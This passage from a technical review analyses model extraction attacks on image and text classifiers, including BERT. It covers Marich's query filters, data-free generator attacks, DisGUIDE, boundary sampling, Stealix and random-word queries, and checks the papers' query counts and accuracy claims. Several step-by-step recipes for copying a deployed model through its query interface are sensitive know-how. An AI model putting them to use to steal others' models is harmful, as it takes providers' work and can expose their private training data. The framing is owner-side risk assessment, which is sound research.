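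Marich starts like the other methods, with a random first batch. Each later round then passes the pool through three filters. In every experiment the second and third filters each kept 80% of what reached them, so if the first one lets through 1,000 inputs, the round goes like this:

1. **Entropy.** Run the substitute on every unsent input in the pool and keep the 1,000 with the highest entropy.
2. **Diversity.** For each of these, compute the gradient of the entropy, which shows how fast the entropy would change with each pixel. Group the gradients into as many clusters as the target has classes, and keep 800 inputs drawn from the clusters.
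3. **Mismatch.** Go back to the inputs sent in earlier rounds and find those where the substitute's output is furthest from the target's answer (again, one for each class). Of the 800, send the 640 that lie closest to these mistakes.

The diversity filter is meant to avoid redundant batches. Two near-identical photographs usually have near-identical entropy gradients, so they fall into the same cluster. Words can't change gradually, so for text the gradient calculation has to use the lists of numbers that a language model converts words into.

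The mismatch filter has to estimate the mismatch on a new input, because the copier can't compute it without querying the target. Marich bases the estimate on inputs it has already sent, for which it has the target's answers. It assumes that an input close to an earlier mistake is probably one the substitute also gets wrong. How well this works depends on the measure of closeness. The algorithm compares raw inputs, and two photographs of the same dog against different backgrounds can be far apart pixel by pixel.

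The formulas for these two filters also don't match their descriptions. Both add up an input's squared distances to all the centres (or to all the earlier mistakes) and keep the inputs with the smallest totals. This favours inputs near the average of the centres or mistakes, rather than inputs near any one of them. Suppose there are two centres at −1 and +1 and three candidates at −1, 0 and +1. The outer candidates each total 0 + 4 = 4, while the middle one totals 1 + 1 = 2 and is chosen first, although it belongs to neither cluster. The average of ten misclassified images is a blur, so the mismatch filter would favour images close to that blur. Someone who rebuilds Marich to test their own model should measure the distance to the nearest centre or mistake instead.

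Karmakar and Basu put the filters in this order to save computing time, with the fastest one running on the whole pool. Picking 100 inputs out of 4,500 took 1.8 seconds with the entropy filter, 10.6 with the diversity filter and 41.6 with the mismatch filter. They don't report how accuracy changes when a filter is removed. That would be useful to know, because 64% of the inputs that pass the entropy filter are sent, which means Marich mostly selects by entropy and the other two filters remove only about a third of each batch.

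### Counting the queries

The batches grow as the attack goes on. With B₀ as the starting size, the number of inputs that pass the entropy filter in round t is

Bₜ = 1.02ᵗ × Bₜ₋₁.

The exponent rises each round, so the growth compounds faster than 2% a round. For the attack on a ResNet image classifier, Karmakar and Basu used 500 random queries, a starting size of 750 and ten rounds. In round 1, 765 inputs pass the entropy filter and 0.8 × 0.8 × 765 ≈ 490 reach the target. By round 10, the figures are 2,229 and 1,426. The ten rounds add up to about 7,910 queries, and the first batch brings the total to 8,410. They report 8,429. (A simpler formula in the paper, which ignores the growth, gives 5,300.)

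The same calculation fits only one of the other attacks:

| Target and pool | Queries implied by the settings | Queries reported |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ImageNet photographs | 8,410 | 8,429 |
| CNN for digits, handwritten letters | 6,300 | 6,317 (main text), 1,863 (appendix) |
| Logistic regression for digits, handwritten letters | 2,937 | 1,863 |
| Logistic regression for digits, CIFAR-10 photographs | 627 | 959 |
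| BERT, news stories | 380 | 474 (text and appendix), 1,070 (main table) |

For the CNN (a convolutional neural network, a common type of image classifier), the correct query count is probably 6,317. The other figure, 1,863, looks like a copying error, because it is also the count for logistic regression on the same pool, and the appendix and main text give the same accuracy for the CNN attack. For BERT, a pretrained language model, the accuracies differ as well as the query counts, so there seem to have been two separate runs. Karmakar and Basu's conference slides include both, with 1,070 queries in a table and an accuracy plot whose axis is marked only up to 400.

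None of these totals, including the 8,410 calculated from a single attack's settings, counts the queries used for tuning. Karmakar and Basu searched for the best first batch, starting size, growth rate and number of rounds, and each combination they tried would have required more queries to the target. An owner estimating how many queries a real copier would need with Marich would have to include those as well.

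Karmakar and Basu call Marich significantly query-efficient because, they say, earlier active-learning attacks "use 10k queries to commence". They cite Pal and colleagues, who tested no budget smaller than 10,000 queries and so didn't show that their method needs that many.

### Accuracy in six setups

The targets were a logistic regression (90.8% accurate) and a CNN (94.8%) that classify handwritten digits, a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 (91.8%), and a BERT model that sorts BBC news articles by topic (98.7%). None of the query pools contained the target's training data, and most had nothing to do with its task. For the digit classifiers, the copier sent handwritten letters or CIFAR-10 photographs. The pool for BERT was closer to the target's data because it contained news stories from AG News.

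The table shows the substitute's task accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between runs. The last column divides Marich's lead over random selection by the standard error of that lead, calculated with ten runs for each method. When this ratio is below about 2, chance could easily explain the lead.

| Target | Substitute | Pool | Queries | Marich | Best older rule | Random | Lead over random, in standard errors |
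|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Logistic regression | Letters | 1,863 | 74.0 ± 6.0 | 52.6 ± 3.6 (margin) | 46.9 ± 5.7 | 10.4 |
| Logistic regression | Logistic regression | CIFAR-10 | 959 | 81.1 ± 0.6 | 79.1 ± 1.8 (entropy) | 69.2 ± 3.7 | 10.0 |
| CNN | CNN | Letters | 6,317 | 86.8 ± 1.6 | 85.5 ± 2.5 (least confidence) | 82.5 ± 4.9 | 2.7 |
| ResNet | CNN | ImageNet | 8,429 | 56.1 ± 1.3 | 42.1 ± 1.4 (least confidence) | 40.7 ± 2.6 | 16.8 |
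| ResNet | Pretrained ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 8,429 | 71.7 ± 0.9 | 70.7 ± 0.1 (k-center) | 70.5 ± 2.0 | 1.7 |
| BERT | Pretrained BERT | AG News | 474 | 85.5 ± 6.0 | 79.3 ± 12.7 (entropy) | 76.3 ± 16.8 | 1.6 |

The two rows for the ResNet target are the most informative because they differ only in the substitute. Marich gains 15 points over random selection with a CNN, but only about 1 point with a pretrained ResNet-18. Switching from the CNN to the ResNet-18 adds 30 points under random selection, from 40.7% to 70.5%. A copier who downloads a pretrained model and sends random photographs therefore does far better than one who runs Marich on a CNN. Pretrained models are free and easy to get, so the bottom two rows are closest to what a model owner should expect.

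Marich leads entropy selection by 6.2 points on BERT, the only text target. The standard error of that lead is √((5.96² + 12.67²)/10) = 4.4 points, so the lead is about 1.4 standard errors. Marich may well help on text, but this experiment doesn't establish that it does.

Marich does seem steadier than random selection. The standard deviation for BERT was 6 points under Marich and almost 17 under random selection, so a single random run could easily come out at 60% or 90%. An owner who measures exposure with one random attack of a few hundred queries could get a badly misleading answer.

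As in earlier studies, the older rules (entropy, margin, least confidence and k-center) were unreliable. They did worse than random selection in 7 of 24 comparisons across the six setups. K-center, the most consistent single rule in the tests by Pal and colleagues, did worse than random selection in three of the six setups, once by 13 points.

Marich discards only a third of the queries the entropy rule picks, so its 16-point lead over that rule on the ResNet target with a CNN (56.1% against 40.1%) is surprising. The diversity and mismatch filters might explain the whole gap, or part of it might come from tuning. Karmakar and Basu describe searching for Marich's settings in each experiment, but for the older rules they mention only a modified open-source framework and the same number of queries. Giving each rule its own settings search would settle the question.

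The Marich paper leaves out ActiveThief and Knockoff Nets on the grounds that both need the target's full list of probabilities. This is wrong for ActiveThief, since Pal and colleagues ran their main experiments on labels alone. The omission matters little in practice, because the comparison includes entropy and k-center, which are two of ActiveThief's rules. It is missing ActiveThief's rule based on distance to the decision boundary.

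In another experiment, again with letters as the pool, the substitute's architecture made a large difference. With 5,440 queries, a CNN copied the digit CNN to 91.6% accuracy, while a logistic regression reached only 57.8%. A simple substitute can't reproduce the curved boundaries of a more complex target, however well the copier picks the queries. But a CNN copied the target logistic regression slightly better than another logistic regression did (85.4% against 82.4%, with 5,130 queries).

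The 91.6% result also raises a question about the table above, where the same type of substitute scored almost five points lower (86.8%) on the same target and pool, despite using more queries (6,317). This difference between two experiments in the same paper is larger than Marich's lead over random selection for this target.

Karmakar and Basu claim in their abstract that the copies reach about 60% to 95% of the target's accuracy. The upper figure seems to come from a mix-up. In the main text, they give 86.83% as the accuracy of the logistic regression copied with CIFAR-10 photographs, which is 95.6% of its target's 90.82%. But the main table and the appendix both list 81.06% for that copy and 86.83% for the CNN. Using the tables' figures, the six copies reach between 61% and 92% of their targets' accuracy.

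### How close the probabilities are

Marich aims to match the target's probabilities, so the KL divergence between target and substitute is a more direct test of it than accuracy. Karmakar and Basu also measured this divergence, five times on each of ten substitutes per method. In the main text they put Marich's divergence at about 2 to 4 times lower than the other rules', and in the appendix at 2 to 10 times lower. They show the values as box plots on logarithmic scales. An owner can't tell from such a ratio how close the copy is. In the earlier example, substitute B was three times closer to the target than A, but the two gave exactly the same answers.

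A copier who sees only the target's labels couldn't run this check either. Karmakar and Basu were able to run it because they had trained the target models themselves and could read the probabilities.

The agreement results are more mixed. Marich's developers report that agreement under Marich ranged from almost the same as under the other rules to about 30% higher, depending on the setup. They conclude that Marich copies more faithfully in some cases and about as well as its best competitor in others. Later work citing Marich tends to omit this qualification. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), for example, describes Marich as "achieving high fidelity to the victim model's performance", which also blurs the distinction between agreement and accuracy.

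The logistic regressions copied with Marich also had weights much closer to the target's than those copied with the other rules, but for the CNN, k-center came slightly closer than Marich. This comparison has little value for neural networks, because reordering the units in a hidden layer rearranges the weights without changing any output.

### Membership inference as a test of the copy

Karmakar and Basu could not directly measure how much information a copy holds about its target, so they used a stand-in called membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a given record was in a model's training data. They reason that if the guesses are nearly as good on the copy as on the target, the copy has preserved information about the private data, even though the copier never saw any of it.

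The accuracy of such an attack depends on how many of the test records are members. Karmakar and Basu list the attack's accuracy on members and non-members separately, and from those figures one can work out the mix, and so the score for answering "member" every time. All figures are percentages:

| Target and substitute | Pool | Always answering "member" | Attack on the target | Attack on Marich's copy | Attack on the random copy |
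|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, same | Letters | 75 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 76.7 |
| Logistic regression, same | CIFAR-10 | 75 | 98.0 | 96.3 | 92.2 |
| CNN, same | Letters | 75 | 90.0 | 90.6 | 90.7 |
| ResNet, CNN | ImageNet | 50 | not comparable | 69.6 | 68.1 |
| ResNet, pretrained ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 90 | 93.6 | 90.4 | 90.1 |
| BERT, pretrained BERT | AG News | 50 | not given | 75.2 | 62.8 |

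Marich improves most on random selection for the logistic regression copied with letters, by 8 points, and for the BERT model, by 12. For the CNN and both copies of the ResNet, Marich's copy is about as useful to the attacker as the random one. The 90.4% accuracy for the ResNet-18 is barely above the 90% that always answering "member" would achieve. The attack recognised 99.3% of the members but only 10.5% of the non-members.

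In the main table, Karmakar and Basu combine the two ResNet copies in one row, with the CNN's task accuracy of 56.1% next to the ResNet-18's membership score of 90.4%. The CNN's own score was 69.6%. It falls well outside the 84% to 96% that they give in the abstract as the range for their copies, as does the 75.2% for BERT with 474 queries. (The main table has 94.4% for the BERT run with 1,070 queries.)

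The choice of non-members is a bigger problem, because Karmakar and Basu took them from a different dataset than the members. For the digit classifiers, the members are handwritten digits and the non-members are letters or colour photographs, so an attacker can score well just by telling digits from other kinds of image. This probably explains why the attack on the logistic regression reaches 98% when the non-members are photographs but only 88% when they are letters. To show that a copy leaks private training data, the attack would have to separate the digits used to train the target from similar digits that were not.

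## Generating new queries when no suitable data exist

All the selection rules above need a pool of existing inputs, and a poor pool can lower the substitute's accuracy by far more than a good rule raises it. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) tried several pools on a target that classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 95.5% accuracy. With CIFAR-100 as the pool, the substitute reached 93.5%, but this pool was close to ideal because the two datasets come from the same larger collection. The best substitute reached 66.6% with SVHN's pictures of house numbers and 37.2% with handwritten digits.

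Simple tasks require less carefully chosen queries. When the target model classified images of house numbers with 96.2% accuracy, random noise was enough to train a substitute to over 84% accuracy.

An attacker who has no suitable pool of existing data can generate new queries. Papernot and colleagues did this in 2016 by altering a small set of real images. Most later image methods are data-free attacks, which start from random numbers and use no real images.

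### Training a generator to find disagreement

A data-free attack on an image classifier usually trains two networks. The substitute f̂ learns to copy the target f, as before. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z), and it learns to produce images on which f and f̂ give different answers. Truong and colleagues write the objective as

min over f̂, max over G of the average over z of L( f(G(z)), f̂(G(z)) ),

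where L is the size of the disagreement. The copier alternates between changing G to increase L and training f̂ on new images to reduce it. As the substitute gets better at one kind of image, the generator moves on to another. The attack is therefore adaptive throughout. The rules for picking from a pool have to guess where the substitute is wrong, whereas the generator learns from disagreement that the copier has measured.

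For L, Truong and colleagues sum the absolute differences between the two models' logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. The target returns only probabilities, but the logarithm of each probability equals its logit minus a constant shared by all classes. The logits of the targets they checked averaged almost exactly zero, so subtracting the mean of the logarithms from each logarithm recovers the logits. For example, logits of 2, 0 and −2 give probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14, and subtracting their mean of −2.14 gives back 2, 0 and −2.

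With KL divergence as L, the CIFAR-10 copy reached 76.7% accuracy instead of 88.1%. Truong and colleagues think the accuracy fell because the gradient of the KL divergence shrinks as the substitute approaches the target, which leaves the generator little to learn from.

### Why the generator uses up queries

To improve the generator, the copier needs to know how L changes when each pixel changes. A pixel affects L through both networks. The copier can calculate its effect through the substitute, but calculating its effect through the target would require the target's weights. (Training the substitute doesn't have this problem, because the target's answer to a given image doesn't depend on the substitute's weights.)

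The copier can estimate the missing part by changing the image slightly and querying again. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so changing one value at a time would take 3,073 queries per image. Truong and colleagues instead change all 3,072 values at once, by a small step ε in a random direction u:

gradient ≈ 3,072 × u × [ L(x + εu) − L(x) ] / ε.

Suppose moving an image by ε = 0.001 along direction u raises the disagreement L from 1.500 to 1.502. The slope along u is 2, so moving the image further in that direction should increase the disagreement. If L had fallen, the copier would move the image the other way. Estimating the slope takes two queries per image. Ordinary backpropagation then turns the estimate into changes to the generator's weights.

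A single random direction in 3,072 dimensions is usually almost at right angles to the true gradient, so the estimate is very crude. But it still points uphill, which is enough to train the copy. When Truong and colleagues flipped the estimate's sign at random half the time, the copy's accuracy never exceeded 20%. Averaging over more directions improves the estimate, but it didn't reduce the number of queries needed. The copy took about 10 million queries to reach 85% accuracy with one direction or with three, and 20 million with ten.

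With one direction, the attack uses two of every seven queries to estimate gradients and the other five to train the substitute. It reached 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 million queries and 89.9% with 30 million. On the house-number images, it reached 95.2% with 2 million.

These counts exclude the queries used for tuning, although preliminary tests suggested that accuracy can depend heavily on the settings. When Truong and colleagues tried to reproduce the rival method MAZE, their best CIFAR-10 copy reached 45.6% accuracy, well below what MAZE's developers had reported. An owner who runs one such attack and gets a bad copy therefore learns very little about how vulnerable the target is.

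This version of the attack also needs the target's output probabilities. A step of 0.001 hardly ever changes the target's top class, so with labels alone the estimated slope would almost always be zero.

### DisGUIDE: two substitutes instead of a gradient estimate

*DisGUIDE* (Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues, 2023) avoids the estimate by training two substitutes on the same answers, from different starting weights. The generator is trained to produce images on which the two substitutes disagree. At most one of them can match the target there, so the target's answer will correct at least one. Jindal and colleagues used much the same idea to rank images in a pool.

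Because the copier owns both substitutes, it can calculate the gradient without queries and use every query to train them. It also rewards the generator for covering all the classes evenly. The copier stores up to a million images with the black-box model's answers and trains on three old batches for every new one.

The table compares the task accuracy of the copies with that of Truong and colleagues and of Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*:

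| Target's dataset | Access | Queries | Truong | Sanyal | DisGUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Probabilities | 20 million | 88.10% | 91.24% | 94.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 8 million | – | 84.51% | 87.93% |
| CIFAR-100 | Labels only | 10 million | – | 43.56% | 62.04% |

DisGUIDE reached 88.10% accuracy with 3.13 million queries on average, while Truong and colleagues needed 20 million to reach the same accuracy. Rosenthal and colleagues estimated that 20 million queries cost up to $100,000. At the same price, 3.13 million would cost about $16,000.

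Removing the gradient estimates explains only part of this reduction. The estimates used 5.7 million queries, two-sevenths of the earlier attack's budget, but DisGUIDE used almost 17 million fewer queries than that attack. Its generator also learns from an exact gradient instead of a crude one, and reusing old answers requires no new queries. Some of the reduction may come from how the attacks were compared. DisGUIDE's output is the combined vote of two networks, while the earlier attack produced only one network. The 20 million queries are also the earlier run's whole budget, and it may have reached 88.10% before using them all.

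For the CIFAR-100 result in the table, the target and substitutes had the same architecture, ResNet-18. Accuracy fell to 58.72% when the target was a ResNet-34 and the substitutes were still ResNet-18.

Sanyal and colleagues had already trained the generator without the target's gradients, but they gave it images unrelated to the target's task as a rough guide to what images look like. In their label-only attack, these were random shapes on coloured backgrounds. Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, argue that an attack using such images isn't truly data-free. The objection matters little for measuring a model's exposure to copying, since anyone can draw random shapes.

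*CaBaGe* (2024) creates images with several generators and sends only some of them to the target. Under DisGUIDE's label-only settings, CaBaGe's copies were 1.35 points more accurate on CIFAR-10 and 5.73 points more accurate on CIFAR-100, although the copier started without knowing how many classes the target had.

### Searching along the decision boundary

Biton Dor and Mirsky (2024), in *Efficient Model Extraction via Boundary Sampling*, do without a generator. For a CIFAR-10 target, their attack works like this:

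1. Send the target 20,000 images of random noise.
2. Keep the 6,000 on which the target's highest probability is lowest.
3. Add a little random noise to these to make 20,000 new images, and send those.
4. Repeat for 30 rounds, then train the substitute on all 600,000 answers.

The target is least confident near its decision boundaries, where it is close to switching from one class to another, so the images drift towards those boundaries and then along them. Because the attack ranks images by the target's probabilities and not the substitute's, it has no cold-start problem, and the copier trains the substitute only once. However, it doesn't work when the target returns only labels. *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in Hard Label* describes a label-only attack with a similar aim, which trains a generator to place images evenly along the target's boundaries.

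Biton Dor and Mirsky used 800,000 queries to copy a model that classified small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and 1.4 million to copy one that classified monkey species from larger photographs. They report using 10 to 600 times fewer queries than four earlier attacks, including that of Truong and colleagues, and achieving 4% to 16% higher accuracy. On average, 82% of the adversarial examples made with their copies fooled the target, compared with 60% for the closest competitor.

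Those gains may be partly due to tuning, because Biton Dor and Mirsky searched for good settings for their own attack but ran three of the four rivals with default settings. Their CIFAR-10 target was an AlexNet, an older and simpler network than the ResNet-34 in the DisGUIDE experiments, so their 600,000 queries can't be compared directly with DisGUIDE's 3.13 million. They write in their introduction that the attack can need as few as 4.3 queries per training image of the target, but 600,000 queries come to 12 for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

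The results also seem to contradict those of Orekondy and colleagues, who found that rewarding uncertain answers led their copier to irrelevant photographs. The different starting points may explain the difference, because a copier starting from noise has no set of relevant pictures that it could overlook.

### Revising the prompts of a public image generator

Images made from noise look nothing like the target's data, which is one reason these attacks need so many of them. Public image generators such as Stable Diffusion already produce realistic pictures, so a copier who uses one only has to find the right text prompt. That is hard if the copier doesn't know what the target's classes look like or what to call them. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stealix*, automate the search for a copier who sees only labels and has one real image per class. For each class, the procedure is:

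1. Adjust a prompt until a public model that compares text with images rates it as similar to the real image.
2. Generate ten images from the prompt and send them to the target. The prompt's score is the share that the target puts in the intended class.
3. Put together groups of three images: the real one, a generated one that the target put in the class, and one that it put elsewhere. Adjust a new prompt for each group to resemble the first two images and not the third.
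4. Score the new prompts, keep the best group, and form new groups by mixing and replacing images. Repeat until the budget runs out.

In one example, the class is "bottle" and the third step removes "pool" from the prompt. Each round scores ten prompts with ten images each, so a round takes 100 queries per class, or 1,000 for a target with ten classes. The copier then trains the substitute on all the images, including those the target put in another class.

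Zhuang and colleagues tested Stealix on classifiers for satellite images of land use (EuroSAT), everyday objects (PASCAL VOC), a mix of photographs, paintings and sketches (DomainNet), and CIFAR-10. With a low query budget, Stealix improved the copy's accuracy by up to 22.2% over methods that used class names or handwritten prompts, though typical gains were smaller. The prompt matters because, for example, class names alone don't get the image generator to produce relevant satellite pictures.

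The comparison with pool-based copying is less useful because a real copier would look for a better pool than the ones Zhuang and colleagues gave Knockoff Nets. They had it query the satellite classifier with CIFAR-10 photographs and the CIFAR-10 classifier with satellite images. Stealix also depends on what the public generator has learned to generate, and Zhuang and colleagues found medical images harder for this reason.

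### Copying text classifiers with random words

Most of these image methods don't carry over to text because they rely on small changes to pixels, and a word can't be changed slightly. Following a gradient might mean moving "good" a small distance towards "bad", but there is no word at that point, and the target accepts only words. Replacing the word with its nearest neighbour can change the target's answer in a way the gradient didn't predict. Some algorithms use gradients to choose which word to swap, and Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, tried one in their first experiments with limited success.

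Queries made without any optimisation worked much better. The targets were versions of the language model BERT-large that the researchers had trained further on four tasks: judging whether a film review is positive (SST2), deciding whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another (MNLI), finding the answer to a question in a paragraph (SQuAD), and answering yes-or-no questions about a paragraph (BoolQ). The substitute also started from the public BERT-large.

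One set of queries consisted of random words from Wikipedia, such as "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance add broader protection". The other used real Wikipedia sentences and paragraphs. For tasks with two inputs, one input was derived from the other. For MNLI, the second sentence was a copy of the first with three words replaced at random. For the question tasks, the question was a string of words drawn from the paragraph, with a word like "what" in front and a question mark at the end.

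In most cases, the copier sent as many queries as the target had training examples. Costs are estimates based on Google's prices. Figures are percentages, except for SQuAD, where they are F1 scores, which measure how far the words of two answers overlap:

| Task | Queries | Cost | Target's accuracy | Accuracy, random words | Accuracy, Wikipedia | Agreement, random words | Agreement, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
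| SST2 | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 91.4 | 92.8 | 94.9 |
| MNLI | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 | 80.4 | 82.2 |
| SQuAD | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 86.6 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1 | failed | 66.8 | – | 72.5 |
| BoolQ | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1 | – | 72.7 | – | 84.7 |

The smaller BoolQ copy is weaker than it looks, because always giving the more common answer scores 62.1%.

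On the three classification tasks, label-only access lowered the accuracy of the Wikipedia copies by less than one point. The loss was far greater for two of ActiveThief's image targets. Part of the reason may be that the text targets had only two or three classes, so the top class reveals more of what the probabilities would.

Krishna and colleagues also varied the number of queries. With about 6,700 queries, the film-review copy reached 89.6% accuracy using Wikipedia text but only 75.9% using random words. On MNLI, increasing the number of queries tenfold, to 3.9 million, raised the accuracy of the copy that used Wikipedia text only from 77.8% to 79.3%.

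How well random-word queries work depends on whether the substitute model is pretrained. A question-answering substitute without a pretrained language model scored 79.5 when it learned from the target's answers to real questions, but 58.9 with Wikipedia queries and 55.9 with random words. A pretrained substitute already represents language well, so it only has to learn the task from the target's answers.

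None of these queries was adaptive, but one experiment suggests that an adaptive method for text should look for queries on which similar models agree. Krishna and colleagues trained five SQuAD targets that differed only in their random starting point. The targets' answers had an average overlap of 90.4 on real questions from outside the training data, 53.0 on Wikipedia queries and 41.2 on random words. Copies trained only on the queries with the most similar answers consistently beat copies trained on the same number of randomly chosen queries, and copies trained on the queries with the least similar answers did worst.

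This is compatible with DisGUIDE, which looks for disagreement among substitutes rather than among targets. When several targets trained on the same data disagree about a query, the answer depends largely on chance, so the substitute learns little about the task from it. Disagreement among substitutes means that the answers collected so far don't determine how to respond to the query, and one more could help. The best query would therefore be one on which the targets agree and the substitutes don't. A copier has access to only one target, though, so it can't directly check whether targets agree. Krishna and colleagues suggest measuring agreement among the copies and building it into an adaptive method, but they leave this to future work.

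### Choosing between a pool and generated queries

For text classifiers, a pool is usually enough. Wikipedia is free, and in Krishna and colleagues' tests it beat random words on every task and at every budget where they compared the two. An owner who tests with random words alone will probably underestimate the risk. (For targets that write text, copiers can also fill in templates or ask follow-up questions.)

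For images, the decision depends on what images a copier could find. If the target sorts ordinary photographs, public image pools cover the task reasonably well, and a test with tens of thousands of pool images is more realistic than one with millions of generated images. Under a cap of 10,000 queries a day, a 20-million-query attack would take almost five and a half years. Even without a cap, querying with the CIFAR-100 pool produced a better copy of the CIFAR-10 target than Truong and colleagues' generator did with 30 million queries.

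Testing with generated queries is more realistic when the target's data is rare or private. If a copier could obtain a few examples and public image generators can draw the subject, an attack like Stealix is the one to test, because it needs only labels from the target. Data-free attacks that use millions of queries become realistic when queries cost almost nothing, such as when the model runs on the customer's own device and no provider counts them.

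A model's owner can query it with the data it was trained on, which a copier can't do. Zhuang and colleagues used this as an upper reference point for their attacks. If a substitute trained this way is accurate but one trained on generated images is not, the target is protected mainly because its training data is hard to find or imitate. A new public dataset or image generator could change that.

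## Testing whether adaptive choice beats random choice

Chandrasekaran and colleagues argued in 2020 that model extraction is so similar to active learning that better algorithms for choosing queries in one should also work in the other. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, cite that claim but conclude from their own experiments that a copier's data matters far more than the rule for choosing queries. Both positions have some support in learning theory, which shows that adaptive choice can greatly reduce the number of queries needed, but only under conditions that rarely hold when copying image and text models.

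### What theory allows

The standard example is a half-space, a target that splits its inputs in two with a flat boundary. It returns "yes" if w·x ≥ 0 and "no" otherwise, and the copier has to find the direction of w from these labels alone. If the inputs are spread evenly over all directions, a substitute whose direction is off by θ degrees disagrees with the target on a fraction θ/180 of them.

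With two input features, w can point anywhere on a circle. A copier who chooses queries adaptively can rule out half of the remaining directions with each answer. After six answers, the true direction lies within an arc of 360/64 ≈ 5.6 degrees. The middle of that arc is off by 1.4 degrees on average, which means 0.8% disagreement. With n random queries, the average disagreement is about 1/(2n), so reaching 1% takes about 50 queries.

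With d features and an allowed disagreement of ε, random selection needs on the order of d/ε queries, while the best adaptive methods need about d·log₂(1/ε). No label-only method can do much better, because there are roughly (1/ε)ᵈ half-spaces that differ from one another by more than about ε, and each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number still possible.

Both formulas contain d, so the adaptive advantage comes entirely from replacing 1/ε with its logarithm. How much that saves depends on how good the copy has to be. Ignoring constant factors, the ratio between the two is:

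| Agreement wanted | 1/ε | log₂(1/ε) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 2.3 | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.3 | 3 |
| 99% | 100 | 6.6 | 15 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |

Most label-only copies of image classifiers agree with the original on 60% to 90% of inputs. The half-space ratios don't predict the saving for neural networks, but they suggest that we shouldn't expect adaptive choice to reduce queries a hundredfold for a copy with 80% agreement.

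The saving can also disappear when no candidate matches the target exactly. Halving works because each answer permanently rules out half of the candidates. But if the target's boundary is curved and the substitute's can only be straight, an answer from one region may rule out the substitute that would have been best overall. The copier then has to collect more answers before discarding any candidates.

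Rare classes prolong the cold start. If 50 of the 50,000 inputs in a pool belong to a class missing from the substitute's training data, random selection takes about 1,000 queries on average to find the first one. Until then, an adaptive rule has no answers that indicate the class.

### Competing with someone who already knows the target

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, measure query selection against a different standard, using competitive analysis, which compares an algorithm that learns as it goes with one that knows everything in advance. An attack is c-competitive if it never needs more than c times as many queries as a querier who already knows the target model and only needs to prove that the copy is right.

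For the earlier target with an unknown threshold between 1 and 1,000, someone who already knows that the first "yes" is at 437 can prove it with two queries, 436 and 437. An adaptive copier that repeatedly halves the range needs 10, so the ratio is 5. For a range of about a million, the adaptive copier needs 20 queries and someone who knows the threshold still needs two, so the ratio would be 10.

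Khouna and colleagues apply this to decision trees and to ensembles of trees such as random forests. These models classify rows of a table by comparing one feature at a time with a threshold. The results don't cover neural networks. For each query, the service returns a label and a counterfactual explanation, which is the closest input that would have received a different answer. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that they would have been approved with $2,000 more in income.

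Their algorithm queries the centre of the input space, splits the space at the threshold that the counterfactual reveals, and repeats this in each part. It stops dividing a part when no input there would get a different answer. If the target has n thresholds in total and sᵢ of them are on feature i, the thresholds can cut the space into as many as R = (s₁ + 1)(s₂ + 1)… boxes. In the worst case the algorithm has to find every box, which takes 2R − 1 queries, while the all-knowing querier needs 2n + 1. With 20 thresholds, the ratio depends heavily on how they are spread:

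| Thresholds | Boxes | Algorithm, worst case | All-knowing querier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 on one feature | 21 | 41 | 41 | 1 |
| 10 on each of two features | 121 | 241 | 41 | 5.9 |
| 4 on each of five features | 3,125 | 6,249 | 41 | 152 |

Khouna and colleagues also prove that for two or more features, no algorithm that keeps dividing the space in this way can improve on the worst-case ratio. Querying a corner of each box or a random point in it is no better in the worst case than querying the centre. In the proof, an imaginary opponent sees each query and then places a threshold on one feature right next to the queried point, so that the split leaves the thresholds on the other features intact in both halves.

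Adaptive selection may still be useful for trees. Even the version that queries random points is adaptive, because earlier answers determine the boxes. Real targets are also rarely worst cases. On COMPAS, a five-feature dataset about criminal defendants, the algorithm copied forests of 100 trees exactly with about 130 queries on average, although the forests had almost 6,900 nodes. Two older attacks that train a substitute on counterfactuals used 3,000 queries and reached 98% to 100% agreement on test data.

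The comparison somewhat favors the new algorithm, because its queries return the closest counterfactual within a box that the copier chooses. A service that returns only the closest counterfactual overall would reveal less about its model.

### Whether the data matters more than the choice

Shafran and colleagues describe a copier by its access to in-distribution data (inputs like those the target was trained on), its other data, and its rule for choosing queries. They argue that researchers tend to vary all three at once, which makes it hard to tell why one attack beats another.

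The targets were a CIFAR-10 image classifier with 95.54% accuracy and a BERT model with 83.64% accuracy on the sentence-pair task MNLI. The copier saw the target's probabilities and had a random sample of its training inputs, from 0% to 50% in most tests. In one set of experiments, the copier queried the target with only this sample. In another, it added other inputs, such as pictures of house numbers for the image target and Wikipedia sentences for the text target, until the number of queries matched the size of the training set.

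A random tenth of the training inputs gave 79.21% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 77.85% on MNLI, and half of them gave 92.09% and 81.94%. On CIFAR-10, the extra queries raised accuracy by up to 50% for a copier with only 1% of the training images, but by at most 1.4% for one with half of them.

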